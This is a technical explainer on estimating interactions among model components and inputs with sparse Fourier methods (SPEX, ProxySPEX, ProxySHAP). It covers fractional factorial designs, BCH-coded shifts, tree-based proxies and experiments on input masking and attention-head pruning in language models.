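The regression needs one column for each candidate and one row for each pattern, so with 10,000 patterns, 96 heads and a maximum degree of 4, the table has 35 billion entries. Kang and colleagues consider direct enumeration feasible for small n and d, and they suggest that a refined version of SPEX would first check whether a LASSO is enough. For larger problems, the experimenter needs to find the large coefficients without listing all the candidates, which is possible if the patterns have the right structure.

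### What happens when only some patterns are tested?

Suppose we test only four of the eight patterns in the three-head example: none, B, AC and ABC. Their outcomes are 0, 4, 5 and 5. Heads A and C are always in the same state, so these patterns amount to a small experiment with two switches, one for B and one for A and C together. Its Walsh–Hadamard transform has four values:

- (0 + 4 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 3.5, which is F(∅) + F(AC)
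- (0 + 4 − 5 − 5) / 4 = −1.5, which is F(A) + F(C)
- (0 − 4 + 5 − 5) / 4 = −1, which is F(B) + F(ABC)
- (0 − 4 − 5 + 5) / 4 = −1, which is F(AB) + F(BC)

Each value is the sum of two coefficients. The parity functions of A and C have the same sign in all four patterns, so no calculation on these outcomes can separate their coefficients. The same is true of any two sets that differ by exactly A and C. This merging is called aliasing, a term signal engineers use when two frequencies look identical because the samples are too far apart.

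In three of the four sums, one of the two coefficients is zero, so the sum equals the other coefficient. The fourth sum, −1.5, adds F(A) = −1 and F(C) = −0.5. Mistaking it for F(A) alone would imply that head A raises the outcome by 3 on average, when the correct figure is 2.

### Fractional factorial designs

Statisticians call a balanced selection of this kind a fractional factorial design, the main subject of Box and Hunter's 1961 paper. Each design is defined by the sets whose parity functions are constant across the tested patterns. In the example, the parity function of AC is always +1. Multiplying any parity function by one of these constant functions leaves its values on the tested patterns unchanged, except possibly for sign, so the coefficients of the original function and the product merge.

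A better choice of patterns for three heads is the four that keep an odd number of heads: A, B, C and ABC. Now only the parity function of all three heads is constant, with the value −1, and no two single-head coefficients merge with each other. Instead, each merges with the coefficient of the opposite pair. The outcomes are 4, 4, 1 and 5, and the signed average for head C is

(4 + 4 − 1 − 5) / 4 = 0.5 = F(C) − F(AB)

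A positive value suggests that C lowers the outcome, but switching C on adds 1 in every background. The sign is wrong because A and B are redundant. The other half of the cube (none, AB, AC and BC) gives F(C) + F(AB) = −1.5, which makes C's effect look three times as large as it is. Averaging the two results gives the correct coefficient, −0.5.

The resolution of a design, usually written as a Roman numeral, is the size of the smallest nonempty set whose parity function is constant over the design. The first selection has resolution II, so the coefficients of single parts can merge with each other. The second has resolution III, so the coefficients of single parts merge with those of pairs. In a design of resolution V, the coefficients of single parts and pairs don't merge with one another.

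Sengupta's experiment on training small language models used a resolution V design. Of the 32 combinations of five changes, it tested the 16 with an odd number of changes: five with one, ten with three and one with all five. This design can't separate the effect of each change from the interaction of the other four, or the interaction of each pair from that of the remaining three. The largest measured interaction, 0.0122 nats of prediction loss, could therefore come from the interaction between the optimiser and the replacement of attention layers, from the interaction among the gate, extra normalisation and expert layers, or from both. Sengupta also points out that a measured effect could be small because two large effects with opposite signs cancel. Running the other 16 combinations, or a few well-chosen ones, could separate these effects.

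A fractional factorial design fixes in advance which coefficients will be added together, and the experimenter assumes the higher-order ones are small. With hundreds of parts and a few important interactions in unknown places, it is hard to choose a design that keeps all the important coefficients separate. Another approach is to let coefficients combine at random, then use further measurements to identify which one produced each large sum.

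### Identifying a coefficient by its changes of sign

We can get the information by flipping the state of one head in every tested pattern. If we flip A in the patterns none, B, AC and ABC, we get A, AB, C and BC, with outcomes 4, 4, 1 and 5. Every coefficient whose set contains A now enters its sum with the opposite sign.

| Merged sets | Original sum | Sum after flipping A | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
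| ∅ and AC | 3.5 | 3.5 | no change, so the set is ∅ |
| A and C | −1.5 | 0.5 | more than one coefficient |
| B and ABC | −1 | −1 | no change, so the set is B |
| AB and BC | −1 | 1 | sign reversed, so the set is AB |

A sum that contains a single nonzero coefficient can only stay the same or reverse its sign. The second sum does neither, so it contains at least two nonzero coefficients. Merging the coefficients in another way can separate them. In the patterns none, A, BC and ABC, heads B and C are always ablated together, and A's coefficient merges only with that of ABC, whose coefficient is zero. This gives F(A) = −1. Subtracting it from −1.5 leaves F(C) = −0.5.

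Like the sparse Möbius algorithm, this method saves measurements only when there are many parts and most coefficients are close to zero.

Signal-processing researchers developed this approach well before anyone used it to explain language models. *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (Scheibler and colleagues, 2013) recovered sparse spectra by deliberate aliasing followed by repeated subtraction, and *SPRIGHT* (2015) extended the idea to noisy measurements. *Efficiently Learning Fourier Sparse Set Functions* (Amrollahi and colleagues, 2019) considered random linear codes for the merging step, which spread small sets roughly evenly over the sums. SPEX builds on heavily modified versions of these methods. Kang and colleagues report that the original SPRIGHT algorithm failed on every problem in their study.

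### How SPEX works

SPEX chooses all its patterns before running the model. The design works like b master switches, each connected to a random half of the parts. A part is on when an odd number of its master switches are on. Trying all settings of the master switches gives 2^b patterns, and the Walsh–Hadamard transform of their outcomes gives 2^b sums, called bins. In the three-head example, b is 2, one master switch controls A and C, and the other controls B.

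To find the bin of a set T, count how many parts of T each master switch controls. The bin depends only on which of these counts are odd. If M is the table of connections, with a 1 for each connection and a 0 elsewhere, and T is a column of zeros and ones that marks its members, the bin is j = MT, calculated with the rule 1 + 1 = 0. Each bin is the sum of all the coefficients that fall into it:

U(j) = Σ F(T), over all T with MT = j

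With b = 8 there are 256 bins. For 96 heads, each bin merges about 2^88 coefficients, but almost all of them should be close to zero. The method relies on large coefficients landing in different bins. If a spectrum has 86 large coefficients and they land in bins at random, the probability that a given one shares its bin with no other large coefficient is (255/256)^85, or about 72%. SPEX uses three independent tables of connections, so the chance that a large coefficient shares its bin with another in all three is about 2%.

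**Shifts.** The next task is to find out which set is behind each large sum. SPEX repeats the 2^b patterns with a chosen group of parts flipped. If P is the flipped group, each coefficient changes sign when its set has an odd number of parts in P:

U_P(j) = Σ (−1)^|P∩T| F(T), over all T with MT = j

If the sets are small, flipping groups of parts takes far fewer repetitions than the n needed to flip one part at a time. For example, seven parts can be numbered from 1 to 7 in binary. The first shift flips the parts whose first binary digit is 1, and the second and third shifts do the same for the other two digits. Part 5 is 101 in binary, so its coefficient changes sign under the first and third shifts but not the second. Three shifts are enough to identify any single part.

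These shifts are not enough for larger sets, because different sets can produce the same changes of sign. For example, the pair of parts 1 and 4 (001 and 100) has the same changes as part 5 (101). SPEX therefore takes its shifts from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, which guarantees that all sets of up to t parts have different sign sequences and needs only about t log₂ n shifts. Kang and colleagues set t to 5 because most of the large interactions they found had fewer than five parts.

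To decode a bin, SPEX divides each shifted sum by the unshifted one and records a change of sign when the ratio is negative. Small coefficients in the same bin act as noise and can make some of these signs wrong, so Kang and colleagues treat the sequence of signs as a message sent over a noisy channel. A standard decoder for BCH codes then recovers the set of parts. It is guaranteed to succeed if the number of parts in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. With t = 5, this allows three wrong signs for a pair and none for a set of five parts. SPEX also tries alternative readings of the least certain signs, those with ratios near zero, which sometimes recovers a set beyond this limit.

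SPEX accepts a decoded set only if it belongs in the bin it was decoded from and its sign sequence closely matches the measured sums. To estimate the set's coefficient, SPEX multiplies each shifted sum by the sign expected for that set and averages the results, which partly cancels the other coefficients in the bin. It then subtracts the estimate from the matching bin in each of the three connection tables. This may leave another coefficient alone in its bin, so SPEX repeats the decoding until it finds nothing new. Applying the inverse transform to the final sets and coefficients gives a prediction for every pattern.

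### How many patterns does it need?

With C connection tables and p shifts, plus the unshifted patterns, the number of ablations is at most

C(p + 1)2^b

For 93 to 215 inputs, the BCH code has 40 shifts. With C = 3 and b = 8, the total is 3 × 41 × 256 = 31,488 patterns. Reducing b saves many measurements but leaves fewer bins, so there are more collisions.

| Inputs | Shifts | b = 4 | b = 6 | b = 8 |
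|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–36 | 27 | 1,344 | 5,376 | 21,504 |
| 93–215 | 40 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 31,488 |
| 974–1,992 | 55 | 2,688 | 10,752 | 43,008 |

Increasing the number of inputs more than 50-fold only doubles the number of patterns required. The computing time after the measurements also grows slowly. Kang and colleagues estimate that it is proportional to s·d·n log n for s large coefficients of degree at most d, compared with at least n^d for methods that enumerate all the sets. They leave a theoretical analysis of accuracy to future work, so the evidence that the algorithm finds the right coefficients in language models is experimental.

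The design has no advantage for very small problems. Fourteen inputs have only 16,384 possible patterns, fewer than the 21,504 measurements planned in the table, so some measurements must be repeats.

### Experiments on language models

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX by masking words or sentences in the input, not by ablating heads or other internal parts of a model. Their experiments therefore show how well the algorithm handles functions computed by real language models, but they do not measure the spectrum of ablation outcomes.

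The first of the three tasks was sentiment analysis of 160 movie reviews, grouped by length. The outcome was the positive-review logit of DistilBERT, a small encoder. The other two tasks, DROP and HotpotQA, used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 100 examples each. DROP requires steps such as adding or counting facts in a paragraph, and HotpotQA requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. For both, the outcome was the probability of the model's original answer after masking. The switches were words for sentiment analysis and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA.

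Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness (R²) on 10,000 fresh random masks per example. They compared SPEX with methods that score each input individually, including LIME, SHAP and the Banzhaf value. LIME fits an additive model with a LASSO, giving more weight to patterns near the unmasked input. They also tested methods that enumerate all interactions up to a chosen size, of which Faith-Banzhaf generally did best. All results below use b = 8, and a dash means the enumeration was too large to produce a result.

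| Task and number of inputs | Coefficients in SPEX | SPEX | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf, pairs | up to 3 | up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment, 16–31 | 209 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – |
| Sentiment, 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Sentiment, 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 | – | – | – |
| Sentiment, 512–1,013 | 86 | 0.73 | 0.61 | – | – | – |
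| DROP, 32–63 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – |
| DROP, 256–511 | 57 | 0.48 | 0.43 | – | – | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 96 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 79 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 | – | – |

SPEX beats LIME in every row. Its advantage is most impressive for movie reviews of more than 500 words, where it reaches 0.73 with about 86 coefficients. Most words therefore have no coefficient of their own, yet SPEX predicts the outcomes better than additive models that can score every word. Its perfect result for reviews of 8 to 15 words is less impressive, because the number of measurements is close to or above the number of possible patterns.

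Where enumeration is feasible, Faith-Banzhaf is sometimes more accurate than SPEX. On HotpotQA, the second-order version is slightly more accurate with 32 to 63 sentences, and the third-order version leads 0.72 to 0.67 with 16 to 31 sentences. On DROP, the gap between the methods narrows as the texts get longer, from 0.29 at 32 to 63 words to 0.05 at 256 to 511.

### Reading the degrees from the results

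The enumerated fits also give a rough test of the low-degree assumption. Faith-Banzhaf estimates the best approximation that uses sets of up to d parts, so each time d rises by one, the increase in R² estimates the share of variance at the added degree. The Banzhaf value is suitable for estimating the additive share because its regression weights all patterns equally.

For reviews of 16 to 31 words, the Banzhaf value has an R² of 0.75, so about 75% of the variance is at degree 1, with 18% at degree 2 and 5% at degree 3. For HotpotQA with 8 to 15 sentences, the shares at degrees 1 to 4 are about 38%, 25%, 14% and 7%, leaving 16% for higher degrees or fitting error. A large fitting error is unlikely because there are many more measurements than candidate sets. Questions that require several facts apparently produce considerably more high-order interactions than sentiment does, even in short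 texts.

### What does the unexplained variance mean?

If SPEX's estimates were exact, the unexplained variance would equal the sum of the squared coefficients it left out, by Parseval's identity. For the longest texts in the table, the unexplained share is 27% for sentiment, 52% for DROP and 43% for HotpotQA. Random measurement error is unlikely to account for much of this, since a model's score for a fixed answer is nearly the same every time.

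Some of the missing variance may come from many small coefficients. SPEX cannot decode a coefficient that is too small to distinguish from the others in its bin, but many such coefficients can add up. The HotpotQA results suggest this. Inputs of 32 to 63 sentences have between 529 and 2,017 sets of up to two sentences. Fitting a coefficient for every such set explains 59% of the variance, while SPEX's 79 coefficients explain 57% even though they can include larger sets. SPEX must therefore have missed some of the variance at degrees 1 and 2. Interactions of more than five inputs, which the decoder is not designed to find, may also account for some of the missing variance. Collisions and errors in the estimated coefficients also lower R², and the published figures do not separate these causes.

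The small number of coefficients in the output is weak evidence that the true spectrum is sparse. Kang and colleagues report that only about 10^−100 percent of the coefficients in their fits are nonzero, but with hundreds of inputs, any list short enough to store would be a similarly tiny fraction of the 2^n coefficients. The relevant evidence is how much variance the list explains. By that measure, the sparsity assumption is a good approximation for short movie reviews and a fair one for long reviews, but for DROP at 256 to 511 words it leaves more than half of the variance under random masking unexplained.

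### Do the recovered interactions matter?

Kang and colleagues also tested the fits near the unmasked input, which random masks rarely reach. They used each method to choose a few inputs whose removal should change the outcome most, then removed them and measured the change. On texts with 32 to 63 inputs, removing the inputs chosen with SPEX changed the outcome more than removing those chosen with the other methods for DROP and HotpotQA, and about as much as with second-order methods for sentiment. This tests whether a fit can be used to find influential inputs, but not whether it accurately predicts the size of their effect.

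HotpotQA also has human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's ten largest interactions overlapped more with these labels than the third-order methods' interactions did, whether SPEX used 1,344, 5,376 or 21,504 patterns. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's largest three-way interaction was between the three labelled sentences. A model could answer correctly using other sentences, so agreement with the labels doesn't prove that an interaction is right.

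A more direct check used a harmless version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX assigned negative coefficients to many words in the problem's last sentence, which mentions that pulling the lever could cause physical strain. This was surprising because the strain is another reason to give the correct answer, which is not to pull the lever. Removing the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, consistent with the negative coefficients.

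### Using the method on internal parts

The algorithm requires only components that can be switched on or off and a numerical outcome, so it could also be applied to attention-head ablations. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which falls in the range that needs 31,488 patterns with b = 8. At one pattern per second, measuring these patterns would take under nine hours. Averaging the outcome over many texts would take proportionally longer, and larger models would also add time.

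Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX may need too many measurements for many applications and can fail when the spectrum is not sparse. They also note that SPEX fixes all its patterns in advance, so it cannot use early results to choose more informative ones. Butler and colleagues reduce the number of measurements by using a hierarchy among interactions, in which a large interaction usually has subsets that also matter.

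## How can a fitted proxy model reduce the number of ablations?

SPEX searches for each large coefficient separately. ProxySPEX instead uses the hierarchy among them, in which sets with large coefficients usually have subsets with large ones too. It runs the network only to measure the outcomes of a modest number of random ablation patterns. It then trains a proxy, a model that takes much less compute to run, to predict those outcomes, and computes the proxy's exact spectrum.

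### Do large interactions have large subsets?

Butler and colleagues measure hierarchy with the direct subset rate (DSR). Take the k largest coefficients and call their sets the list. For each set on the list, remove one part at a time and calculate the share of the resulting smaller sets that are also on the list. The DSR is the average of these shares:

DSR = (1/k) Σ_T (1/|T|) Σ_{i∈T} [T without i is on the list]

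The outer sum runs over the list, and the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The empty set has no parts to remove, so it counts as 1.

In the paper's example, the list is ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The empty set scores 1. The sets {1} and {2} also score 1, because removing their only part leaves the empty set. The set {1, 3} scores 1/2, because removing part 3 leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing part 1 leaves {3}, which is not. The DSR is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

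Two related measures treat {1, 3} differently. The staircase rate is the share of sets we can build from the empty set by adding one part at a time without leaving the list. Here it is 4/4, since we can reach {1, 3} through {1}. The strong hierarchy rate counts a set only if all its subsets are on the list, so {1, 3} fails and the rate is 3/4.

Butler and colleagues calculated these rates for 20 movie reviews of 256 to 512 words and 20 captioned images, each with 60 to 85 words and image patches. The DSR was above 80% in both tasks for every list length they tried. The staircase rate was nearly 100%, and the strong hierarchy rate fell somewhat as the list grew but remained high.

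Single parts inflate all three measures because each part automatically scores 1 once the empty set is on the list. The network that succeeds with at least two of its three heads has five nonzero coefficients, for ∅, A, B, C and ABC. The DSR is 4/5, even though ABC is the only interaction and none of the pairs within it are on the list. A rate calculated for interactions alone would be more informative.

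The tested spectra were also estimates, which Butler and colleagues obtained by running SPEX on each example until R² exceeded 0.9. SPEX does not assume a hierarchy, so it did not create the pattern, but the unexplained variance of up to 10% could come partly from interactions whose subsets lack large coefficients.

One reason to expect hierarchy is that an AND or OR term gives every non-empty subset of its parts a Fourier coefficient of the same size. In the three-head example, the term 4(a OR b) produces the coefficients of A, B and AB, each equal to −1. If a few AND and OR terms describe a network's outcomes, the spectrum will be hierarchical unless the terms cancel. This argument applies to heads as well as words.

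### From random patterns to a spectrum

ProxySPEX draws its patterns uniformly at random, so each part stays on with probability 1/2. Butler and colleagues used α·n·log₂ n patterns for n parts in most of their tests, with α between 2 and 8. For 96 parts, this is 1,264 to 5,057 patterns, compared with up to 31,488 for SPEX with b = 8. The formula is a rule of thumb based on compressed sensing and the assumption that the number of large coefficients is proportional to n.

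The proxy consists of gradient boosted trees. A decision tree splits patterns by the state of one part at a time and predicts the same outcome for all patterns in the same final group, or leaf. Boosting adds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. A learning rate scales down each tree's contribution.

Butler and colleagues tried 500, 1,000 and 5,000 trees, learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, and maximum depths of 3, 5 and unlimited. They chose among these settings by five-fold cross-validation, which fits the trees to four fifths of the data, tests them on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth.

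ProxySPEX then extracts the spectrum of the fitted trees and keeps only the largest coefficients. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full list for both movie reviews and captioned images. Finally, ProxySPEX re-estimates the retained coefficients by regression on the measured outcomes, but only if this lowers the cross-validation error.

Dropping small coefficients also has a limited effect on the scores of single parts. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) proves a bound on the resulting change in SHAP values, which are Shapley values for a model's inputs. The bound depends on the total energy of the dropped terms.

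### The spectrum of a decision tree

The extraction method comes from Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024), in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, who build on work by Kushilevitz and Mansour from the early 1990s. Suppose a tree splits first on part i. Let f_off and f_on be the functions that its two branches compute, and let χ be the parity function of part i, which is +1 when the part is off and −1 when it is on. Then

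f = (1 + χ)/2 · f_off + (1 − χ)/2 · f_on

The first factor is 1 when part i is off and 0 when it is on, and the second factor is the reverse. Neither branch needs to split on i again, so multiplying a branch's parity function by χ simply adds i to its set. Collecting the terms gives, for every set T without i,

F(T) = (F_off(T) + F_on(T)) / 2

F(T with i) = (F_off(T) − F_on(T)) / 2

Each leaf is a constant, so its only coefficient is that of the empty set. We apply the two formulas at every split, from the leaves up to the root. Each application is the sum-and-difference step of the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform, restricted to sets that occur in the tree.

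In the three-head example, a tree needs two splits to represent the contribution of heads A and B. If A is on, they contribute 4 whether B is on or off. If A is off, the tree splits on B, and they contribute 4 if B is on and 0 if B is off.

| Part of the tree | ∅ | A | B | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A off, with a split on B | (0 + 4)/2 = 2 | 0 | (0 − 4)/2 = −2 | 0 |
| A on | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole tree | (2 + 4)/2 = 3 | (2 − 4)/2 = −1 | (−2 + 0)/2 = −1 | (−2 − 0)/2 = −1 |

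Head C needs a second tree with one split and the values 0 and 1. Its coefficients are 0.5 for ∅ and −0.5 for C. The transform is linear, so adding the spectra of the two trees gives the spectrum of the whole example: 3.5 for ∅, −1 each for A, B and AB, and −0.5 for C.

The same formulas limit how many coefficients a tree can have. Each set in a branch's spectrum produces at most two sets in the tree's spectrum. If each branch has at most K coefficients, the tree has at most 2(K + K) = 4K. A leaf has one coefficient, so a tree with d levels of splits has at most 4^d. None of its sets contains more than d parts, because no path contains more than d splits.

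The bound is 1,024 coefficients for a tree of depth 5 and about 5 million for 5,000 such trees. The actual numbers are lower because the same sets of parts recur across branches and trees. At depth 2, the bound is 16, but a tree has only six coefficients even if its two branches split on different parts.

Gorji and colleagues instead use these spectra to compute SHAP values. Their switches are binary features of the data, so one spectrum describes a model's predictions for all inputs, and a closed formula converts it into SHAP values for each input. For models other than trees, they first estimate a sparse spectrum. They justify this with theory and experiments on fully connected networks, so their work gives weaker support for sparsity in transformers.

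### Which interactions do trees miss?

The algorithm grows trees greedily, choosing at each step the split that most reduces the squared error, without considering later splits. If all patterns have equal weight, the best prediction before any split is F(∅). Splitting on part i changes this to F(∅) + F(i) when the part is off and F(∅) − F(i) when it is on, which reduces the mean squared error by F(i)². In the three-head example, the reduction is 1 for A or B and 0.25 for C, so the tree starts with A or B.

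Suppose the greedy algorithm splits on A. Among patterns with A off, the coefficient of B is F(B) + F(AB) = −2, so a further split on B reduces the error there by 4. Among patterns with A on, the coefficient is F(B) − F(AB) = 0, so splitting on B does not reduce the error. The algorithm therefore produces the tree in the table. It finds the interaction by comparing single parts at each step, without testing pairs.

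This works because A has a coefficient of its own. A split on a new part reduces the error only if some set with a nonzero coefficient contains that part and otherwise only parts already split on along the same path. If the outcome is the parity of five parts, the first four splits on those parts don't reduce the error, and the fifth removes all of it. The algorithm would therefore choose the first four only by chance. With 96 parts, four random splits along a path would all be on those five parts about once in 660,000 tries.

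Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness with a synthetic function that has only ten nonzero coefficients. Each belongs to a randomly chosen set of five parts and has a random value between −1 and 1. The boosted trees fitted this function poorly despite its sparsity. SPEX decodes each set separately, so its design does not depend on smaller sets having large coefficients.

They also tested a function with random coefficients on ten sets of five parts and all their subsets. On this function, boosted trees were much more accurate than an additive LASSO, random forests or neural networks. Boosting and random forests both use trees, but a random forest averages trees that are each fitted to the whole function, while boosting can divide a sum among its trees, as with the A-and-B tree and the C tree above.

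Trees are good at finding hierarchical interactions and may miss others, so a spectrum from ProxySPEX is poor evidence that the network's own spectrum is hierarchical. Testing the fit on fresh random patterns gives an upper bound on how much it missed. If R² is 0.9 on those patterns, the omitted interactions account for at most 10% of the variance.

### How many measurements does it save?

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and an additive LASSO on four tasks, masking inputs as in the earlier SPEX experiments. Movie reviews, DROP and HotpotQA came from those experiments, and the fourth task used captioned images from MS-COCO. For the images, the switches were caption words and image patches, and the outcome was how well CLIP, a model of images and text, matched each image to its caption. They measured each method's R² on 1,000 fresh masks per example.

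ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness. At three levels of faithfulness, Butler and colleagues report that SPEX needed 12.8, 10.6 and 8.6 times as many runs for movie reviews, and 8.9, 9.0 and 6.7 times as many for captioned images. Total time fell by a smaller factor, about 3 for reviews and 5 for images, because fitting the trees also takes time. With the same number of masks, SPEX is often faster. The time saving should be greater for larger models, because their runs take up more of the total time.

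The LASSO did reasonably well with few masks but stopped improving as the number grew, since it had no terms for interactions. ProxySPEX was more faithful even with the fewest masks and kept improving. Its average advantage was about 15% to 25%, depending on the number of masks. SPEX needed many masks just to compete with the LASSO.

These comparisons don't show whether trees are necessary. A captioned image with 85 switches has only 3,656 sets of up to two parts, so a LASSO that included pairs would also have been feasible. It is unclear which model produced the HotpotQA results, because Butler and colleagues name Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the main text and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in the appendix.

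Another test, on patterns near the unmasked input, was to choose a few parts whose removal would change the outcome most. This search is difficult when parts interact, but a sparse fit makes it manageable. Butler and colleagues convert the fit to AND terms and represent each term by a 0/1 variable. Linear constraints ensure that a variable is 1 only if all the parts in its term are on. Standard integer programming software can then find the best set to remove.

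The three-head example shows why this can do better than ranking parts individually. The best additive approximation, 1 + 2a + 2b + c, ranks A and B above C for removal, but removing either A or B alone changes nothing. The full spectrum correctly identifies C as the head to remove first. In Butler and colleagues' tests, removing the inputs selected by ProxySPEX changed the outcome over 20% more than removing those selected by the LASSO.

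### Training images as the parts

The switches can also be training examples. The kept set S then contains the images used to train a model, and f(S) measures how well that model classifies one test image, as the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. Measuring each outcome requires training a new model, which takes a lot of compute.

Butler and colleagues used existing results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Earlier researchers had trained 300,000 models, each on half of the 50,000 training images. Training that many models takes a huge amount of computation, but the number is only 0.38·n·log₂ n, where n is the number of training images. This is a far smaller multiple of n·log₂ n than in the masking tests. The training images form about 1.25 billion pairs, so listing every pair as a candidate for a regression would be impractical.

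Butler and colleagues fitted ProxySPEX to the results for 60 test images. The strongest redundant interactions were often among very similar training images, as expected of near-duplicates. The strongest synergistic interactions often involved images that seemed to contribute different features. The evidence is mainly pictures of the selected images. They describe their rule for selecting synergistic images as a heuristic, and for one test image of a frog, the rule selected redundant images of birds, which they attribute to strong higher-order interactions.

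Using Möbius coefficients may contribute to such problems, because these coefficients describe models trained on only a few images, while every measured model was trained on about 25,000. Average interactions would have stayed much closer to the measurements.

### ProxySHAP and the limits of correcting the proxy

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), a different research group, introduced a successor called ProxySHAP in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. They criticise ProxySPEX on two grounds. Extracting the spectrum of a tree of depth d can take time proportional to 4^d, so many coefficients have to be discarded when trees are deep. The extracted interactions also describe the proxy, so collecting more ablation patterns does not guarantee that they will match the network's.

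ProxySHAP avoids the first problem by calculating interaction scores directly from the leaves. For an average (Banzhaf) interaction, each leaf whose path includes all the parts of a set contributes its value, halved once for every other part on the path. The sign changes once for each part of the set that is off on that path. In the tree for A and B, the only nonzero leaf whose path includes both heads has the value 4, with A off and B on, so it contributes −4, which is the correct interaction. The calculation takes one pass over the tree for each set.

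To address the second problem, ProxySHAP can estimate the interactions in the proxy's errors and add them to the proxy's own. For Fourier coefficients and uniformly random patterns, this correction would be

F(T) ≈ F_proxy(T) + average of (−1)^|S∩T| (f(S) − f_proxy(S))

The average runs over the tested patterns. Suppose the proxy captures everything in the three-head example except the AB interaction. Its error is then −1 times the parity function of A and B, so the correction for AB is exactly −1, which is correct. But for every other set, the correction is the average of m random values of ±1, which is typically about 1/√m in size when it should be 0.

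With 96 heads and 5,000 patterns, this noise is about 0.014 per coefficient. But there are 4,560 pairs, so correcting all of them would add about 4,560/5,000 = 0.91 to the squared error, nearly as much as the missing interaction's energy of 1. Correcting all 142,880 triples would add about 29.

Thies and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for Shapley interactions of two or more parts. Their sampling method draws patterns of every size equally often, and with it the variance of the correction for interactions of k parts can grow in proportion to n^(k−1)/m. They recommend the correction mainly when there are fewer than 30 parts or when m is much larger than n^(k−1).

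On 54 datasets, including tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP estimated interactions with lower errors than ProxySPEX and other methods, often by orders of magnitude. ProxySPEX had been the most accurate earlier method when few measurements were available, a finding from a competing group that independently supports ProxySPEX. In a test on 200 captioned images with CLIP, ProxySHAP gave better explanations than ProxySPEX in about a tenth of the computing time. The correction made ProxySHAP much slower without improving the results.

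Some of the tabular tests may favour tree proxies because the models being explained were boosted trees, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of model, including transformers and graph networks. Thies and colleagues also tried a linear regression with interaction terms as the proxy, a comparison missing from the ProxySPEX experiments. The regression was competitive with trees and sometimes more accurate, but it became impractical with many inputs or high-order interactions. For a small group of heads, it would be sensible to try first.

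Both methods are available in shapiq, an open-source Python package. Its version of ProxySPEX keeps enough coefficients to cover about 95% of the proxy's energy, rather than a fixed number, and then re-estimates them with ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients. It reports interaction scores such as Shapley interactions, so researchers who want the Fourier spectrum have to extract it from an intermediate step. For ProxySHAP, shapiq can calculate the correction from patterns that were not used to fit the proxy, which helps because trees overfit their training data and make the remaining errors look smaller than they are.

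## What have random ablations of attention heads shown?

Experimenters who ablate random sets of heads can fit an additive model, with one coefficient per head, or take more measurements and estimate interactions too. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Madry, 2024) fits an additive model, using linear regression to predict a model's output from the list of ablated components. With uniform sampling, such a regression estimates only the degree-1 part of the spectrum.

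Later researchers disagree about whether that is enough. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (AIhub, 2026), by the developers of ProxySPEX, argues that a model's behaviour rarely comes from isolated components, so interpretability methods must capture interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats interactions as noise and still finds small sets of heads that a task depends on.

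### Pruning 96 heads at a time

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They studied the first three layers, layers 14–16 and the last three layers separately, leaving all other heads on. For each group of 96 heads, they drew 5,000 ablation patterns uniformly at random. They set the output of each ablated head to zero and scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads in its layer to compensate. For example, if half of a layer's heads remained, they doubled those heads' outputs.

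The outcome was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice US history questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Measuring each pattern took about 1.7 seconds on one GPU, so 5,000 patterns took about two and a half hours.

The practical aim was to prune the model, removing heads while keeping accuracy as high as possible. Butler and colleagues used the fitted function to search for the best set of heads to keep, then tested the pruned model on 111 other questions from the same subject. They compared ProxySPEX with two simpler methods. One was an additive LASSO fitted to the same 5,000 outcomes. The other, best-of-5,000, drew 5,000 random patterns that kept the required number of heads and chose the one with the highest accuracy on the 120 questions. Best-of-5,000 needs new measurements for each pruning level, while one fitted function can be used for every level.

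ProxySPEX outperformed both methods in all three layer groups, whether it kept 50%, 66% or 83% of the heads. Its lead was 2 to 11 percentage points in the first three layers, 1 to 6 points in the middle layers and 1 to 3 points in the last three.

These leads are hard to interpret because one test question is worth 0.9 points. A 1-point lead is a single question, and the largest lead is about twelve questions. If two pruned models differed on ten questions, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies would be about 2.8 points, so leads of 1 to 3 points could easily be due to chance. All nine comparisons favour ProxySPEX, which is stronger evidence than most of the individual leads, but the comparisons are not independent because they use the same test questions.

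The lighter pruning levels also lie outside the range of the data, so both ProxySPEX and the LASSO have to extrapolate there. A uniformly random pattern keeps about 48 of the 96 heads, with a standard deviation of about five. Only about four of the 5,000 patterns would keep 64 heads or more, and none would come close to 80.

### Interactions in early and late layers

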